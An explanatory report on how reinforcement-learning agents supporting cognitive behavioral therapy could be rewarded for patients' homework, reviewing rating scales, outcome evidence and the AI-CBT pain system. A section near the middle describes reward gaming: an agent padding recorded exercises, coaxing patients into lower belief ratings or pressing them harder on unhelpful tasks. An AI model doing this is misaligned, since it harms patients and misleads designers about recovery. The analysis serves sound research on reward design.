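# Rewarding CBT Agents for Skill Practice and Homework Between Sessions

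## CBT homework and what an agent could be rewarded for

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a psychotherapy widely used for depression and anxiety disorders. It is meant to change unhelpful habits of thought and action. A course usually lasts five to twenty sessions, and much of the work happens between them. Therapist and patient agree on a specific exercise, called homework. The patient tries it in everyday life, and the two discuss it at the next session. Aaron Beck, who created CBT, stressed homework from the start, as Tang and Kreindler note in *Supporting Homework Compliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2017).

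Software can take over some or all of the therapist's part in this cycle. If the software learns by trial and error, its designers have to choose a number for it to increase. That number could be how much time people spend in the app or how much they practice outside it.

### One week of therapy

Ruth is an invented patient. She keeps the books for a building firm, has felt low since the spring, and eats lunch in her car because she believes her colleagues want her gone. On Monday she tells her therapist that a colleague, Martin, walked past her desk without a greeting. They agree on two exercises for the week. She will write down one such moment and examine it on paper, and on Thursday she will eat in the canteen. She does the writing on Wednesday evening. On Thursday she gets as far as the canteen door, sees Martin and goes back to the car. The following Monday the therapist asks about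 both exercises before anything else, and they plan a smaller step, lunch in the canteen with the one colleague she likes.

Each stage of that week has its own rules. Haller and Watzke (2020), in *The Role of Homework Engagement, Homework-Related Therapist Behaviors, and Their Association with Depressive Symptoms*, trace four of them to Beck. The therapist should describe the task clearly, give a convincing reason for it, ask how the patient feels about it so as to deal with obstacles in advance, and sum up progress at the review. Under the Newcastle Cognitive Therapy Centre's manual for scoring therapists, a session's agenda should also include the previous homework. Failed attempts like Ruth's are common. Tang and Kreindler report non-adherence rates of roughly 20 to 50 per cent among adults, based on surveys of practitioners. They advise both therapists and apps to stress completion over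 outcome, because patients who look for quick relief get discouraged.

### Four kinds of homework

Ruth's Wednesday exercise was to fill in a thought record. This means writing down the situation, the automatic negative thought ("he wants me gone") and the feeling that followed, then listing the evidence for and against the thought and looking for a more realistic alternative. The theory is that her misery comes more from how she interprets Martin's silence than from the silence itself, so the exercise focuses on her interpretation.

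People who are depressed tend to stop doing things that used to give them pleasure or a sense of competence. Activity scheduling puts some of these back in the diary at fixed times, such as a swim on Saturday or an overdue letter on Sunday. It is part of a broader method called behavioral activation, which aims to lift depressed mood.

Going to the canteen was an exposure exercise for Ruth. She expects something bad to happen there, and because she stays away, she never finds out whether it would. Exposure puts her in the feared situation so that her expectation can change and she can stop avoiding it. The therapist and patient usually rank situations from mildly to intensely frightening, and in gradual exposure the patient starts with the mildest and works up. People can also fear bodily sensations. For example, people with panic disorder may spin on the spot or breathe fast to bring on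 the dizziness they dread.

Relaxation homework, such as slow breathing or tensing and releasing one group of muscles after another, targets bodily tension. Many CBT courses include it alongside the other three types, but it doesn't test any belief. *Grant Report on Anxiety-CBT* reports that among 17 anxious young people who practised relaxation without exposure, those who did more of this homework tended to improve less.

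### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. Suppose an app supports Ruth between her Monday sessions. The *state* is the information the app has about her at a given moment, such as half past eleven on Thursday: it is a working day, she rated her mood that morning at 3 out of 10, and she skipped her last exercise. The app then chooses an *action*, which can be to remind her about the canteen, offer a smaller exercise or leave her alone. Some hours later the app receives a *reward*, say 1 if she reports that she ate in the canteen and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "on a working day after a skipped exercise, offer a smaller one". Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward grows.

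In this sense, the software receives the reward, which is not a badge or compliment for Ruth. The app can praise every attempt she makes while its designers count something much narrower toward the reward. In this example, her mood is part of the state but not the reward. The app uses her mood to choose an action, but a worse mood on Friday doesn't lower the app's reward.

A simple learning rule keeps a running estimate, V, of the reward to expect from an action in a given state, and corrects it after each trial:

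$$V_{new} = V_{old} + \alpha\,(R - V_{old})$$

Here R is the reward received and α is the learning rate, which lies between 0 and 1. If the app's estimated reward for a lunchtime reminder is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.6 if Ruth goes to the canteen and falls to 0.4 if she stays in the car.

*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to the patient. On this account, Ruth walks into the canteen strongly expecting harm, no harm comes, and she learns from the gap between what she expected and what happened. During a week of app-guided homework, the app learns which message gets Ruth to enter the canteen, while Ruth learns whether the canteen is dangerous. The app can get better at its task for months without Ruth learning anything, which causes much of the trouble with using practice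 as a reward.

An app that keeps learning from its users applies a rule of this kind after every Thursday, so what Ruth and others do in May changes its policy by June. Developers usually train a language model before release, and afterwards its weights, the numbers that determine its replies, stay fixed. The model can use Ruth's last thought record in its next reply, but her lunch doesn't change the weights unless the developers collect such records and train the model again. This limits the choice of reward. An app that keeps learning can be rewarded for real homework, even if reports of it arrive days later. In training before release, the patient may be a second language model playing a part. There is then no real homework, so the reward has to come from the text of the conversation.

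### Four things a reward could count

Engagement, measured by logins, messages and minutes in the app, is easy to record, but it can increase without helping the user. Lenhard, Mitsell and colleagues (2019), in *The Internet Intervention Patient Adherence Scale for Guided Internet-Delivered Behavioral Interventions*, found that among 148 children and adolescents in internet-delivered CBT, activity on the platform did not correlate with improvement. A person who has mastered an exercise may also need the app less, and a reward for engagement would then fall even though she had improved.

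A reward based on homework could count any of four things.

**Assignment** measures whether the session ended with the agent assigning a specific exercise. *Assessing Causal Pathways and Targets of Implementation Variability for EBP use* describes a similar measure for human therapists, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which observers score recorded sessions from 0 to 6 on each of eleven items, including the use of homework. Assignment is easy to reward when training a language model because it is visible in the transcript. But it measures only what the agent does, so the score would not fall if Ruth spent every lunch in her car instead of doing the exercise.

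**Completion** counts whether the person did the assigned exercise, regardless of how well. A plain count gives reading a chapter the same weight as going to a lunch the person fears. In the telephone therapy that Haller and Watzke studied, 22 patients received 411 tasks and completed 92.5 per cent of them, but the largest group of tasks, 142, was reading and other educational work.

The same problem appears in an app for panic disorder that *Does remote match reality?* (Spies, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compares with face-to-face CBT. More than 85 per cent of the app's users finished all nine lessons, but only 56.4 per cent did the recommended minimum of five exposure exercises, and a quarter recorded none. The trial's overall adherence score averaged lessons, diary entries and exercises, and users needed 75 per cent to pass. A user who scored 100 per cent on lessons and diary entries could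 therefore pass with 25 per cent on exercises.

**Practice quality** is how closely the person followed the method that should make the exercise work. For a thought record, this means weighing real evidence, and for an exposure, it means facing what they fear and staying with it.

**Generalization** means using a skill in a new situation, without the app's prompt or help. Three weeks after the canteen, Ruth's sister cancels a visit. Ruth thinks "she's sick of me", stops, remembers that her sister has a sick child, and carries on with her evening, though nobody assigned her this practice. Generalization is close to the purpose of homework. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* explains that therapists set practice outside the session so that skills will carry over to daily life.

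Patients can do better at completing homework than at generalizing from it. Haller and Watzke had raters listen to recorded telephone sessions and score several aspects of homework from 0 to 4. The average score was 3.08 for carrying out the task as agreed and 2.19 for using the strategies in difficult phases. The second score measures generalization only roughly, because the raters did not separate prompted from unprompted use and could score this item in fewer sessions (142 against 181). Still, an agent rewarded for completion would have had little left to gain with these patients, even though their use of the strategies in difficult phases was well short of the maximum.

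### How clinicians rate homework

The scales available for measuring these definitions are patchy. *Assessing compliance with homework assignments* (Kazantzis, Deane and Ronan, 2004) reviewed 32 studies and found that 23 relied on a single source of information and only four shared a measure. The vast majority did not measure quality. Little had changed by 2017, when a review cited by Haller and Watzke found that two of 25 depression studies measured it.

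Scales that measure how much homework a patient did have only a few points. In *Treatment Engagement as a Predictor of Therapy Outcome Following Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, a study of autistic children, therapists scored homework 2 if it was fully done, 1 if partly done and 0 if not done. Zeros were rare, so the researchers merged them with the ones, and the scores no longer distinguished a child who had done most of the work from one who had done none. *The Behavior Avoidance Test*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), used a six-point scale from earlier work by Primakoff and colleagues, which runs from not attempting the homework to doing more than the therapist requested. The top rating is harmless in a research record, but using the scale as a reward would reward an agent most when the patient did more than requested, whether or not the extra work helped.

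Judging the quality of homework requires a standard. In the face-to-face trial in Spies and colleagues' comparison, therapists rated quality from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 3 (excellent), based on how well the patient had applied the reasoning behind the treatment. They rated quantity separately, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (more than assigned). Patients rated their own completion from 0 to 6.

The most explicit rating anchors come from OCD treatment, which combines exposure with *response prevention*, in which the patient does not perform the ritual that would bring relief. Tjelle, Opstad and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Adherence as Predictor of Outcome in Concentrated Exposure Treatment*, used a scale with three items, each scored from 1 to 7. One item rates the share of assigned exposures the patient attempted, and another rates the share of urges resisted. On the quality item, a 4 means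 the patient made a good effort but gave in to compulsions during or after the exposure, a 5 means compulsions or safety aids were minimal, and a 7 means the patient did every attempted exposure as assigned.

Haller and Watzke's own scale has seven items, including intensity, time spent, benefit and difficulty. It would work better as a research measure than as a reward. The total rises when the patient reports fewer difficulties, so easier homework scores higher, and the benefit item mixes the results of practice into a measure of the practice itself. Agreement between raters was only moderate (0.68 on average, where 1 is perfect), even after 54 hours of training.

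Homework ratings also depend on who gives them. In the face-to-face panic trial, patients gave themselves 4.99 out of 6, while their therapists' average rating for quantity, 1.34, fell below the mark for "as assigned". In Tjelle and colleagues' OCD sample, therapists gave higher ratings than patients did (6.23 versus 5.66 out of 7). Kazantzis and colleagues proposed the Homework Rating Scale in 2004 to improve on the poor measures in use, and it began as a self-report form. For her thesis, Sachsenweger (2010) had clients, therapists and independent observers fill in its second version at each session, which is thorough but far more than an app could ask for.

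Lenhard and colleagues had the treating clinician rate work pace, engagement, communication, motivation and login frequency from 0 to 4 each. These ratings correlated with improvement, unlike the platform's own counts. But the clinicians made them halfway through and at the end of treatment, when they could probably see who was getting better.

### Hard cases

Four situations strain the definitions. The table shows what each count would register.

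| Case | Assignment | Completion | Practice quality | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought record filled in without conviction | yes | yes | depends on the scale | no |
| Exposure that avoids the feared part | yes | yes | low | no |
| Silent reappraisal, never logged | no | no | no | yes by definition, nothing in the data |
| Recovered person who stops the exercises | only if the agent keeps assigning | no | no | only if an occasion arises |

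**Thought record completed without a change in belief.** Ruth fills in every column about Martin. She writes that he was on the phone and may not have seen her, but she doesn't believe any of it. In *A Brief, Affordable, Broad-Access Transdiagnostic Intervention (Project RE-THINK) for Adolescents*, adolescents rated their belief in the negative thought from 0 to 100 per cent before and after a thought record. Ruth would put 80 both times. A reward for completion should still credit her, because she did what she had agreed to do.

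A reward for quality should not be based on how far her belief rating falls. The fall is a result of the exercise and is weak evidence of how well she did it, and an agent could produce it by coaxing her into giving a lower second rating. Some negative thoughts are also true. If Martin does want her gone, an honest second rating would still be 80.

Scoring the worksheet itself is more promising. *Leveraging routine clinical materials and mobile technology to assess CBT fidelity* reports that raters needed about seven minutes to score the worksheets from one session, and that in preliminary work the scores were associated with later changes in symptoms. The same work found that patients' symptoms predicted the quality of worksheets done at home, so it would be fairer to compare Ruth's worksheets with her own earlier ones than with other users'. Her worksheet should score well if she weighed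 the evidence and remained unpersuaded, and poorly if she copied the alternative from the app's suggestions. The 80 should be part of the agent's state, as a reason to try something else next, perhaps a question to Martin.

**Exposure without the feared part.** Ruth eats in the canteen, but at half past two, when it is empty, and with headphones on. The app counts the completed task as a success and raises its estimate for the reminder. Ruth has learned almost nothing, because she was afraid of her colleagues' faces and no colleagues were there. The OCD scale caps the quality score at 4 when a patient gives in to compulsions, and Ruth's exposure should be scored similarly. Some evidence supports this strictness. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* reviews a study of 7- to 13-year-olds in which behaviour such as checking for exits or carrying safety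 aids during exposure was associated with a smaller fall in anxiety.

The aid can be a person. Wille, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of Non-Response*, interviewed eight people whose OCD had not improved enough after a four-day course of exposure. Their therapists had rated them highly for completing the planned exposures and for practicing spontaneously. Some said they had felt safe because the therapist was there, and the researchers suggest the therapist's presence may have worked as a safety cue. The researchers did not interview patients who had responded to the treatment, and those patients might have said the same. But an app that sends encouragement to Ruth's phone while she eats could plausibly have a similar effect, and it would also raise completion.

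So this exposure should count as completed but not as done well, unless the empty canteen was the agreed first step on Ruth's exposure ladder, in which case she did it properly. Scoring the quality of an exposure requires a record of what the person feared and which part of it she had agreed to face.

Ruth reappraises her sister's cancelled visit but never tells the app, so the event that most deserves credit in these examples goes unrecorded. Lenhard and colleagues similarly note that patients in internet-delivered CBT may keep practising without logging in. If the designer enters the missing report as a zero, the agent will lower its estimate of the value of the actions that taught her the skill. If the agent instead asks every evening whether she has reappraised anything that day, it gets the data, but her use of the skill is no longer unprompted. It is better to treat an unlogged week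 as missing data and to test separately what she can do without the app.

By autumn Ruth has recovered. She eats with her colleagues most days and seldom has the old thought, so she reasonably stops filling in thought records. An agent rewarded for the total amount of homework she does now earns less because she has recovered, which gives it an incentive to keep her doing homework. An agent rewarded for assigning homework can keep setting exercises that she ignores. Her stopping should not lower the agent's reward. One fix is to count how often she uses the skill as a share of the occasions that call for it, and to leave out weeks with no such occasions.

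That requires knowing whether there was an occasion, which the homework log doesn't show. The people Wille and colleagues interviewed also stopped practising. They had a 30-day plan of exposures to do alone after the course. Some kept it up for weeks, but all of them eventually went back to their old patterns. Their silence and Ruth's would look the same in an app's records, and telling them apart would take a symptom questionnaire or a conversation.

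## Whether practice between sessions brings recovery

Ruth's app can record within hours whether she ate in the canteen, but her recovery may take months to show. That delay is why designers use practice as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome they want. The case for this proxy has three premises: people who practise more improve more, practice causes part of that improvement, and the link would hold if designers trained an agent to increase practice. Dozens of studies support the correlation, and fewer trials support the causal claim. The claim about training an agent rests mostly on reasoning.

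### People who practise more improve more

In this research, *compliance* means how much of the assigned homework a patient did. *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy* (Deane, Kazantzis and Ronan, 2000) pooled 27 studies with 1,702 people and found a correlation of r = .22 between compliance and outcome. (An r of 0 means no linear relation, and an r of 1 means a perfect positive one.) *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes* (Mausbach, Moore and colleagues, 2010) pooled 23 studies published between 2000 and 2008, with 2,183 people, and found an average of r = .26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .19 to .33. The average was similar across disorders, at .22 for anxiety, .24 for depression and .27 for substance use.

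Effect sizes in individual studies ranged from .08 to .93, more variation than chance would produce. The tables list only 20 effect sizes, and for ten studies the researchers had to use a regression coefficient or a semi-partial correlation instead of a plain correlation. The direction of the result is still fairly safe, since they calculated that it would take 618 more studies with null results to cancel it.

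The most recent of the three meta-analyses, *Quantity and Quality of Homework Compliance* (Kazantzis, Whittington and colleagues, 2016), separates how much homework people did from how well they did it. It pooled 17 studies with 2,312 clients and reported results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. At the end of treatment, g for quantity was 0.79 across 15 studies, which corresponds to an r of roughly .37. For quality it was 0.78, but this came from only three studies with 417 people, and the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.53. At follow-up, g for quantity had fallen to 0.51. For quality it was 1.07, again from three studies, with an interval from almost zero to more than two.

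So there are good theoretical reasons to reward practice quality, but the evidence that it predicts recovery better than a plain count is thin.

Treatment over the internet is closer to what an agent would deliver, and some of the associations there are larger. In *The effects of component‐specific treatment compliance in individually tailored internet‐based treatment*, homework compliance accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in how much depression fell. The figure was about 20 per cent for panic, social anxiety, stress and insomnia, but only 3 per cent for worry, and the association with pain was not significant. In *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT*, persistence (modules started and activities completed) predicted a larger fall in depression scores. Intensity of engagement did not, which fits Lenhard and colleagues'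 null result for platform activity.

*Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes*, however, reports no association between homework and improvement in depressive symptoms, either in CBT or in a mindfulness-based version of it. Almost all participants did at least one assignment a week, which the researchers suggest may already have been enough.

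### What r = .26 means for one patient

Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here about 7 per cent. Suppose depression scores fall by an average of 10 points over a course of treatment, with a standard deviation of 8. For a patient whose homework is unknown, the best forecast is a 10-point improvement, and the range that would cover 95 per cent of such patients runs from 6 points worse to 26 points better. If Ruth does more homework than five patients in six, her forecast rises to 12 points, but the range for patients like her is only slightly narrower, from 3 points worse to 27 points better.

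If amount of homework and improvement both follow a bell curve, the patient who did more homework also improved more in about 58 of every 100 pairs of patients, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

This weakness matters less for training an agent than for a prognosis, because an agent learns from thousands of weeks of data and the noise averages out. An agent that raised every user's homework from the average amount to Ruth's would give each of them about two extra points of improvement if practice caused the whole correlation, but no extra improvement if practice caused none of it, regardless of how many users the agent had.

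### Weaker evidence in children

The averages above come mostly from adults. In *The Importance of Practicing at Home During and Following Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Klein, Hagen and colleagues (2024) identified only three studies that tested for a link between homework and outcome in children with anxiety disorders, and none found one. Of three studies of depression in young people, one found that homework predicted outcome and two did not.

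Klein and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that homework is unimportant for children. The studies measured different things (minutes spent, tasks done, share of tasks done) at different points in treatment, and children are poor at tracking their practice time. The homework also covered everything in the programme, from reading about anxiety to facing a feared situation, and there is little research on which parts are effective. The results in *Grant Report on Anxiety-CBT* suggest that the type of homework matters. When the treatment was relaxation without exposure, more practice was associated with less improvement, but in the project's CBT group, whose homework included exposure, it was associated with more improvement.

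The results are more favourable for OCD, where treatment relies on exposure. Pine, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Homework adherence in exposure-based CBT for youth with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, followed 137 people aged 7 to 17 through ten sessions in eight weeks and analysed data from 133. At each session from the second on, the therapist rated the past week's homework from 0 (none done) to 6 (all done, with effort beyond the assignment). Independent evaluators rated OCD severity. Each extra point in the average homework rating was associated with 2.38 times the odds of responding to treatment and 1.71 times the odds of remission. The correlation between average homework rating and severity after treatment was −.27, almost the same size as the adult figure.

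The timing of the homework is more informative. Homework in sessions 2 to 5 had almost no relation to final severity (−.11), while homework in sessions 6 to 10 had a clear one (−.36). Exposure began in the fourth session, and the earlier homework was mainly about understanding OCD and ranking fears. Pine and colleagues conclude that therapists should stress exposure between sessions. That is plausible, but another explanation is that children who were already getting better by session 6 found the homework easier to do.

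### Trials with and without homework

The usual way to test whether homework helps is to give it to some patients and not others. Deane and colleagues pooled these comparisons separately from the correlations and found an effect of r = .36 for including homework in therapy, larger than the .22 for compliance. Freeman (2026), in *Where Does Change Actually Happen in CBT?*, describes a 2010 replication by some of the same researchers. She reports that in studies comparing the same therapy with and without homework, roughly 62 per cent of patients improved with it and 38 per cent without it. These figures are probably a converted effect size and not a count of patients, because they add up to exactly 100 and match a common way of presenting an r of .24 as percentages.

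These trials are the best evidence that homework has an effect. Thase and Callan (2006), in *The Role of Homework in Cognitive Behavior Therapy of Depression*, found the wider literature on depression less convincing, because few studies had quantified homework's causal effect and most of those were too small to detect a modest effect.

The experimenters in such a trial also control only who is assigned homework, whereas an agent would be rewarded for getting patients to do it. Along with the homework, those patients get an explanation of the exercise, a plan for it and a review at the next session, and any of these could help by itself. The result therefore supports assigning homework over not assigning it, but does not show how much a patient gains when completion rises from 60 to 80 per cent, which is the sort of change an agent would be working on.

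The trials could also understate the effect of practice if patients in the comparison group practise unasked. Keith Dobson, a clinical psychologist at the University of Calgary, told Freeman that people in therapy often benefit from trying to live differently even when nobody calls it homework.

### Whether improvement comes first

If improvement makes patients more likely to practise, reverse causation will produce a correlation between practice and recovery across many patients, even if practice does nothing. For example, Ruth has a good weekend and finds the canteen less frightening on Monday, so she goes in. The app records a completed exposure, and her symptom score is lower at the next session. The exposure may have contributed little, because she was already improving.

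The person who rates the homework can also introduce bias. Mausbach and colleagues imagine a therapist reasoning that "he's doing better, so he must be doing his homework". Their breakdown of the results gives this worry some support.

| How the studies measured homework | Average r with outcome |
|---|---|
| Client and therapist ratings combined (2 studies) | .35 |
| Client rating (2 studies) | .32 |
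| Therapist rating (9 studies) | .24 |
| Count of homework handed in (7 studies) | .16 |
| One rating, looking back at the end of treatment | .36 |
| Ratings made session by session | .19 |
| Points on a rating scale | .31 |
| Percentage of assignments completed | .17 |

The correlation between homework and outcome is about twice as large when homework is rated after treatment ends as when it is rated each week. A therapist rating in retrospect already knows the outcome, which may bias the rating. Mausbach and colleagues suggest another explanation for the scale ratings, which may capture the quality of homework as well as the quantity. Among the raters, only the difference between combined ratings and counts was statistically significant, and the combined figure comes from two very different studies. Deane and colleagues had earlier found a stronger link with objective measures, but they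 classed electronic records as objective, while Mausbach and colleagues counted worksheets handed to the therapist. The differences between raters in the 2016 meta-analysis were only tentative.

One of the two studies with combined ratings was by Burns and Spangler, who had retrospective ratings for 521 people in treatment for depression. They used structural equation modeling, which estimates several possible paths of influence at once, to argue that homework leads to improvement. Kazantzis, Ronan and Deane (2001) objected in *Concluding Causation From Correlation* that no such model can establish cause from correlational data and retrospective accounts of homework. They believed that homework helps, but they wanted prospective experiments before anyone called the effect causal.

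Measuring enthusiasm for homework and distress at every session can partly show which affects the other, since a cause has to come before its effect. *Enthusiasm for homework and improvement of psychological distress in subthreshold depression* measured both in people whose depression was too mild for a diagnosis. At the end of each session, they rated how keen they were to do that session's homework. Their distress at the start of a session was not correlated with their enthusiasm (an estimated r of 0.0), which suggests that feeling better did not make them keener on homework. Greater enthusiasm was associated with lower distress at the next session (−.21 to −.24).

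That is the best evidence against reverse causation in this literature, but it is limited because a person may be enthusiastic about homework and still not do it. Enthusiasm may also be a sign of hope, which could lower distress without any homework.

Pine and colleagues' data include weekly homework ratings, but their analysis does not establish that homework came before improvement. Their model related a child's average homework rating in sessions 6 to 10 to the decline in symptoms over the whole course of treatment, so part of the improvement may have come before session 6. The evaluators who rated the OCD did not know which children had received the drug tested in the trial, but the therapists who rated the homework saw the children every week and almost certainly noticed who was getting better, which may have influenced their ratings.

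Reverse causation can also make practice look less useful than it is. Someone who has recovered may stop practicing, as Ruth does in the autumn, and a therapist may set more exercises for a patient who is struggling. In the diabetes trial, the amount of assigned homework may have varied with what each patient needed. These patterns might explain some of the null results.

### Motivation and other shared causes

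A third factor could also cause both the practice and the recovery. A motivated patient does the exercises, but she also listens in sessions, sleeps regular hours and calls her friends back. A patient who trusts the therapist may do more homework and feel better just because of that trust. Therapist skill could also be such a factor. Freeman cites studies of depressed adults and young people in which patients had better outcomes when their therapists were better at integrating homework.

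Researchers can measure some of these factors and check whether homework still predicts outcome. Addis and Jacobson (2000) measured how far depressed patients accepted the *treatment rationale*, the therapist's account of why the therapy should work. A patient who finds this account convincing might both do more homework and recover faster. Acceptance and homework predicted improvement independently of each other, and there was no sign that acceptance worked through homework. This counts against acceptance as the shared cause, but unmeasured factors could still play that role. Neimeyer, Kazantzis and colleagues studied group treatment for 46 depressed outpatients in *Group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression outcomes predicted by willingness to engage*. Willingness to do homework itself predicted outcome, as did compliance and the skill patients acquired.

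Another approach is to compare each patient with themselves over time. Pine and colleagues found that when a child did more homework than was usual for that child, the child's symptoms also declined more steeply. A fixed trait such as conscientiousness cannot explain this pattern, though motivation that varies from week to week could. Adjusting for school performance and parents' education did not change the study's main findings on timing.

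Together with the trials, this evidence makes it likely that practice causes part of the improvement, but how large a part is unknown. The session-by-session figure of .19 is a more cautious starting point than .26, though even .19 may partly reflect factors that affect both practice and improvement.

### When an agent is trained to raise practice

The studies so far measured practice in ordinary therapy, where therapists already influence how much patients practice by encouraging homework. But a therapist also wants the patient to get well and will drop an exercise that isn't helping. An agent rewarded only for the amount of homework done might keep assigning it, so the correlation between practice and recovery might not hold for that agent's patients.

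A little algebra shows why. Suppose the app records P exercises a week. Some of them, U, change something for the user. The rest, X, only add to the count. They might be exercises too easy to teach anything, or reports of exercises that never took place. If each useful exercise lowers the symptom score by b points, then

$$P = U + X, \qquad \text{improvement} = bU + \text{other influences}$$

In records from ordinary therapy, U and X both vary from patient to patient. If they are unrelated to each other and to the other influences, a researcher who plots improvement against P will find a slope of

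$$b \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose b is 2 points and the variance of U is three times that of X. The slope is then 1.5 points per recorded exercise, which is a solid link. If an agent trained on P adds four recorded exercises a week, the old slope predicts a gain of 6 points. The actual gain is 8 points if all four exercises are useful and zero if none is, but P has the same value in both cases.

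The slope came from existing differences between patients, but the gain depends on which part of P the agent changes. The app's learning rule responds only to the reward and does not include b, so training will tend to increase X if X is easier to increase than U. The practice record then looks better while its link to recovery weakens. This is reward gaming, and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

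The link between practice and recovery can also fail when patients really do every exercise. Suppose the old correlation arose partly because motivated patients tended to do more exercises and their motivation also helped them recover. Persistent reminders can get a patient without that motivation to do just as many exercises. She will get whatever benefit the exercises themselves provide, but not the benefit of motivation, so the old correlation will overstate her improvement.

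Training also pushes practice beyond the range that anyone has studied. Pine and colleagues' patients averaged 4.1 on a scale with a maximum of 6, so we can infer little from their results about a child whom an app keeps at the maximum for months. Dobson told Freeman that too much homework can overwhelm patients who are perfectionists or eager to please the therapist. They write thought records that run to pages, or they freeze and stop altogether. An agent would earn a high reward for those pages for some time before the patient froze.

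Rewarding an agent for total practice could also misdirect its help. If the agent could send only a limited number of messages, it would learn to send them to the children whose practice rises most per message. Those may be organised children who would have recovered anyway. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who did less homework than the others in Pine and colleagues' sample, would get fewer messages because each message would increase their practice less. Total practice across the group could then rise with very little change in recovery.

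Designers can't tell from correlation alone which measure will stay more accurate once an agent is trained on it. Retrospective ratings and combined ratings by client and therapist have the highest correlations in the table above, but this may be because the raters' impression of the recovery influenced the ratings. An agent trained on such a rating could raise it by making the patient seem better. A count of homework handed in has a lower correlation (.16) and is easy to pad, but it depends less on the rater's opinion.

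The trials with and without homework give some reason for optimism, because therapists deliberately raised practice and patients improved more. The link between practice and improvement therefore holds when therapists encourage practice in ordinary ways, but it may not hold when a system tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever increases measured practice. Nikolaos Kazantzis, who worked on all three of the homework meta-analyses that Freeman describes, told her that low engagement is "clinical data" and can be a clue that the task or its timing is wrong. For an agent rewarded only for practice, low engagement is only a low reward, and the quickest way to raise it may be to push the patient harder to do the same bad task.

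A trial could test whether increasing practice brings recovery by randomly assigning patients either to an agent trained to raise practice or to the same app with fixed rules. Assessors who knew nothing about the app or the homework would rate symptoms, and researchers could then compare the extra practice with the extra recovery. If the trained agent doubled the number of recorded exposures but symptoms fell no further than under the fixed rules, practice would have failed as a proxy for recovery, however strongly the two had correlated before training.

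## Systems that have learned from what patients did between sessions

Two research systems have learned from what real people did between sessions. AI-CBT, a programme for chronic back pain, chose each week how much therapist time a patient should get. Sam, a virtual coach for smokers, chose how to persuade people to do an exercise before the next conversation. AI-CBT collected a daily rating of skill practice, and Sam's reward came entirely from people's reports about an assigned activity, but neither agent was rewarded for completed CBT homework as such.

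### How AI-CBT chose a session each week

CBT for chronic pain teaches people to manage pain and stay active despite it. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, 2016) set out the plan for AI-CBT, in which an agent would learn from patients' own reports how much contact each of them needed. At the time, the US Department of Veterans Affairs recommended ten hour-long sessions, but half of its facilities had no psychological service for pain. Some patients improve after one or two sessions and others need much more contact, so a fixed course uses scarce therapist time on people who would do as well with less.

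The course had ten weekly modules: an introduction, eight coping skills such as relaxation and pacing, and a final session on keeping the skills up. For homework, most weeks, patients had a goal for the newest skill, such as twenty minutes of relaxation a day, and a goal of walking 10 per cent more each day than they had averaged the week before. Under the protocol, patients in both arms of the planned trial had the same goals, so the agent did not choose the homework, only how the patient would hear from the therapist.

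An automated system phoned each patient every day at a time the patient had picked. The patient used the phone's keypad to enter the day's step count from a pedometer, a rating of skill practice from 0 to 10, and answers about pain and sleep. On Monday morning the therapist received the agent's recommendation for each patient. The options in the trial were a 45-minute phone session (the protocol had planned a full hour), a 15-minute phone session, or a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's reports. The patient then practised for another week and kept answering the daily calls, and the agent used the new answers to update its estimate of the chosen option's value for someone in that condition.

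The protocol named LinUCB as the algorithm for this choice. It is a more elaborate relative of the learning rule in Ruth's example, and it gives every option a score:

$$\text{score}_a = \hat{\theta}_a^{\top}x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

Here x, the state, is the list of numbers that describes the patient's week. The weights θ̂ for option a come from all earlier weeks in which the agent chose that option, so the first term predicts the reward. The second term is large when option a has followed few similar weeks (the matrix A records them), and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. The agent picks the option with the highest score, so it sometimes tries an option because it has little data on it. Under the protocol, every patient began with a full-length session, so the agent made its first choice for each patient in the second week, and what it had learned from other patients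 could already affect that choice.

Piette also planned for a panel of experts who could put limits on the agent. For example, they could require two hour-long sessions for anyone whose activity fell by more than 20 per cent two weeks in a row, whatever the agent had learned.

### What earned the reward

The 2016 protocol used step count as the reward. Piette gave three reasons: steps are an objective measure of physical function, increasing activity is a direct aim of CBT for pain, and national guidelines treat activity as an outcome of such programmes. Skill practice and pain-related functioning were part of the state. Piette proposed to examine after the trial whether a reward that combined steps with symptoms would work better.

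By the time of the trial, the team had already combined them. Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022) reported that the score took in both step counts and pain-related interference, meaning how far pain gets in the way of daily life. The exact formula appears in a later analysis of the trial's data that Piette co-wrote, Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*:

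$$R = \underbrace{\text{change in steps}}_{0 \text{ to } 0.5} + \underbrace{\text{pain interference}}_{0 \text{ to } 0.5} - \text{cost of therapist time}$$

The interference part was the average of the answers to two daily questions, one about enjoyment of life and one about general activity, presumably reversed so that less interference earned a higher reward. The penalty was 0 for a recorded message, 0.02 for a short call and 0.06 for a long one.

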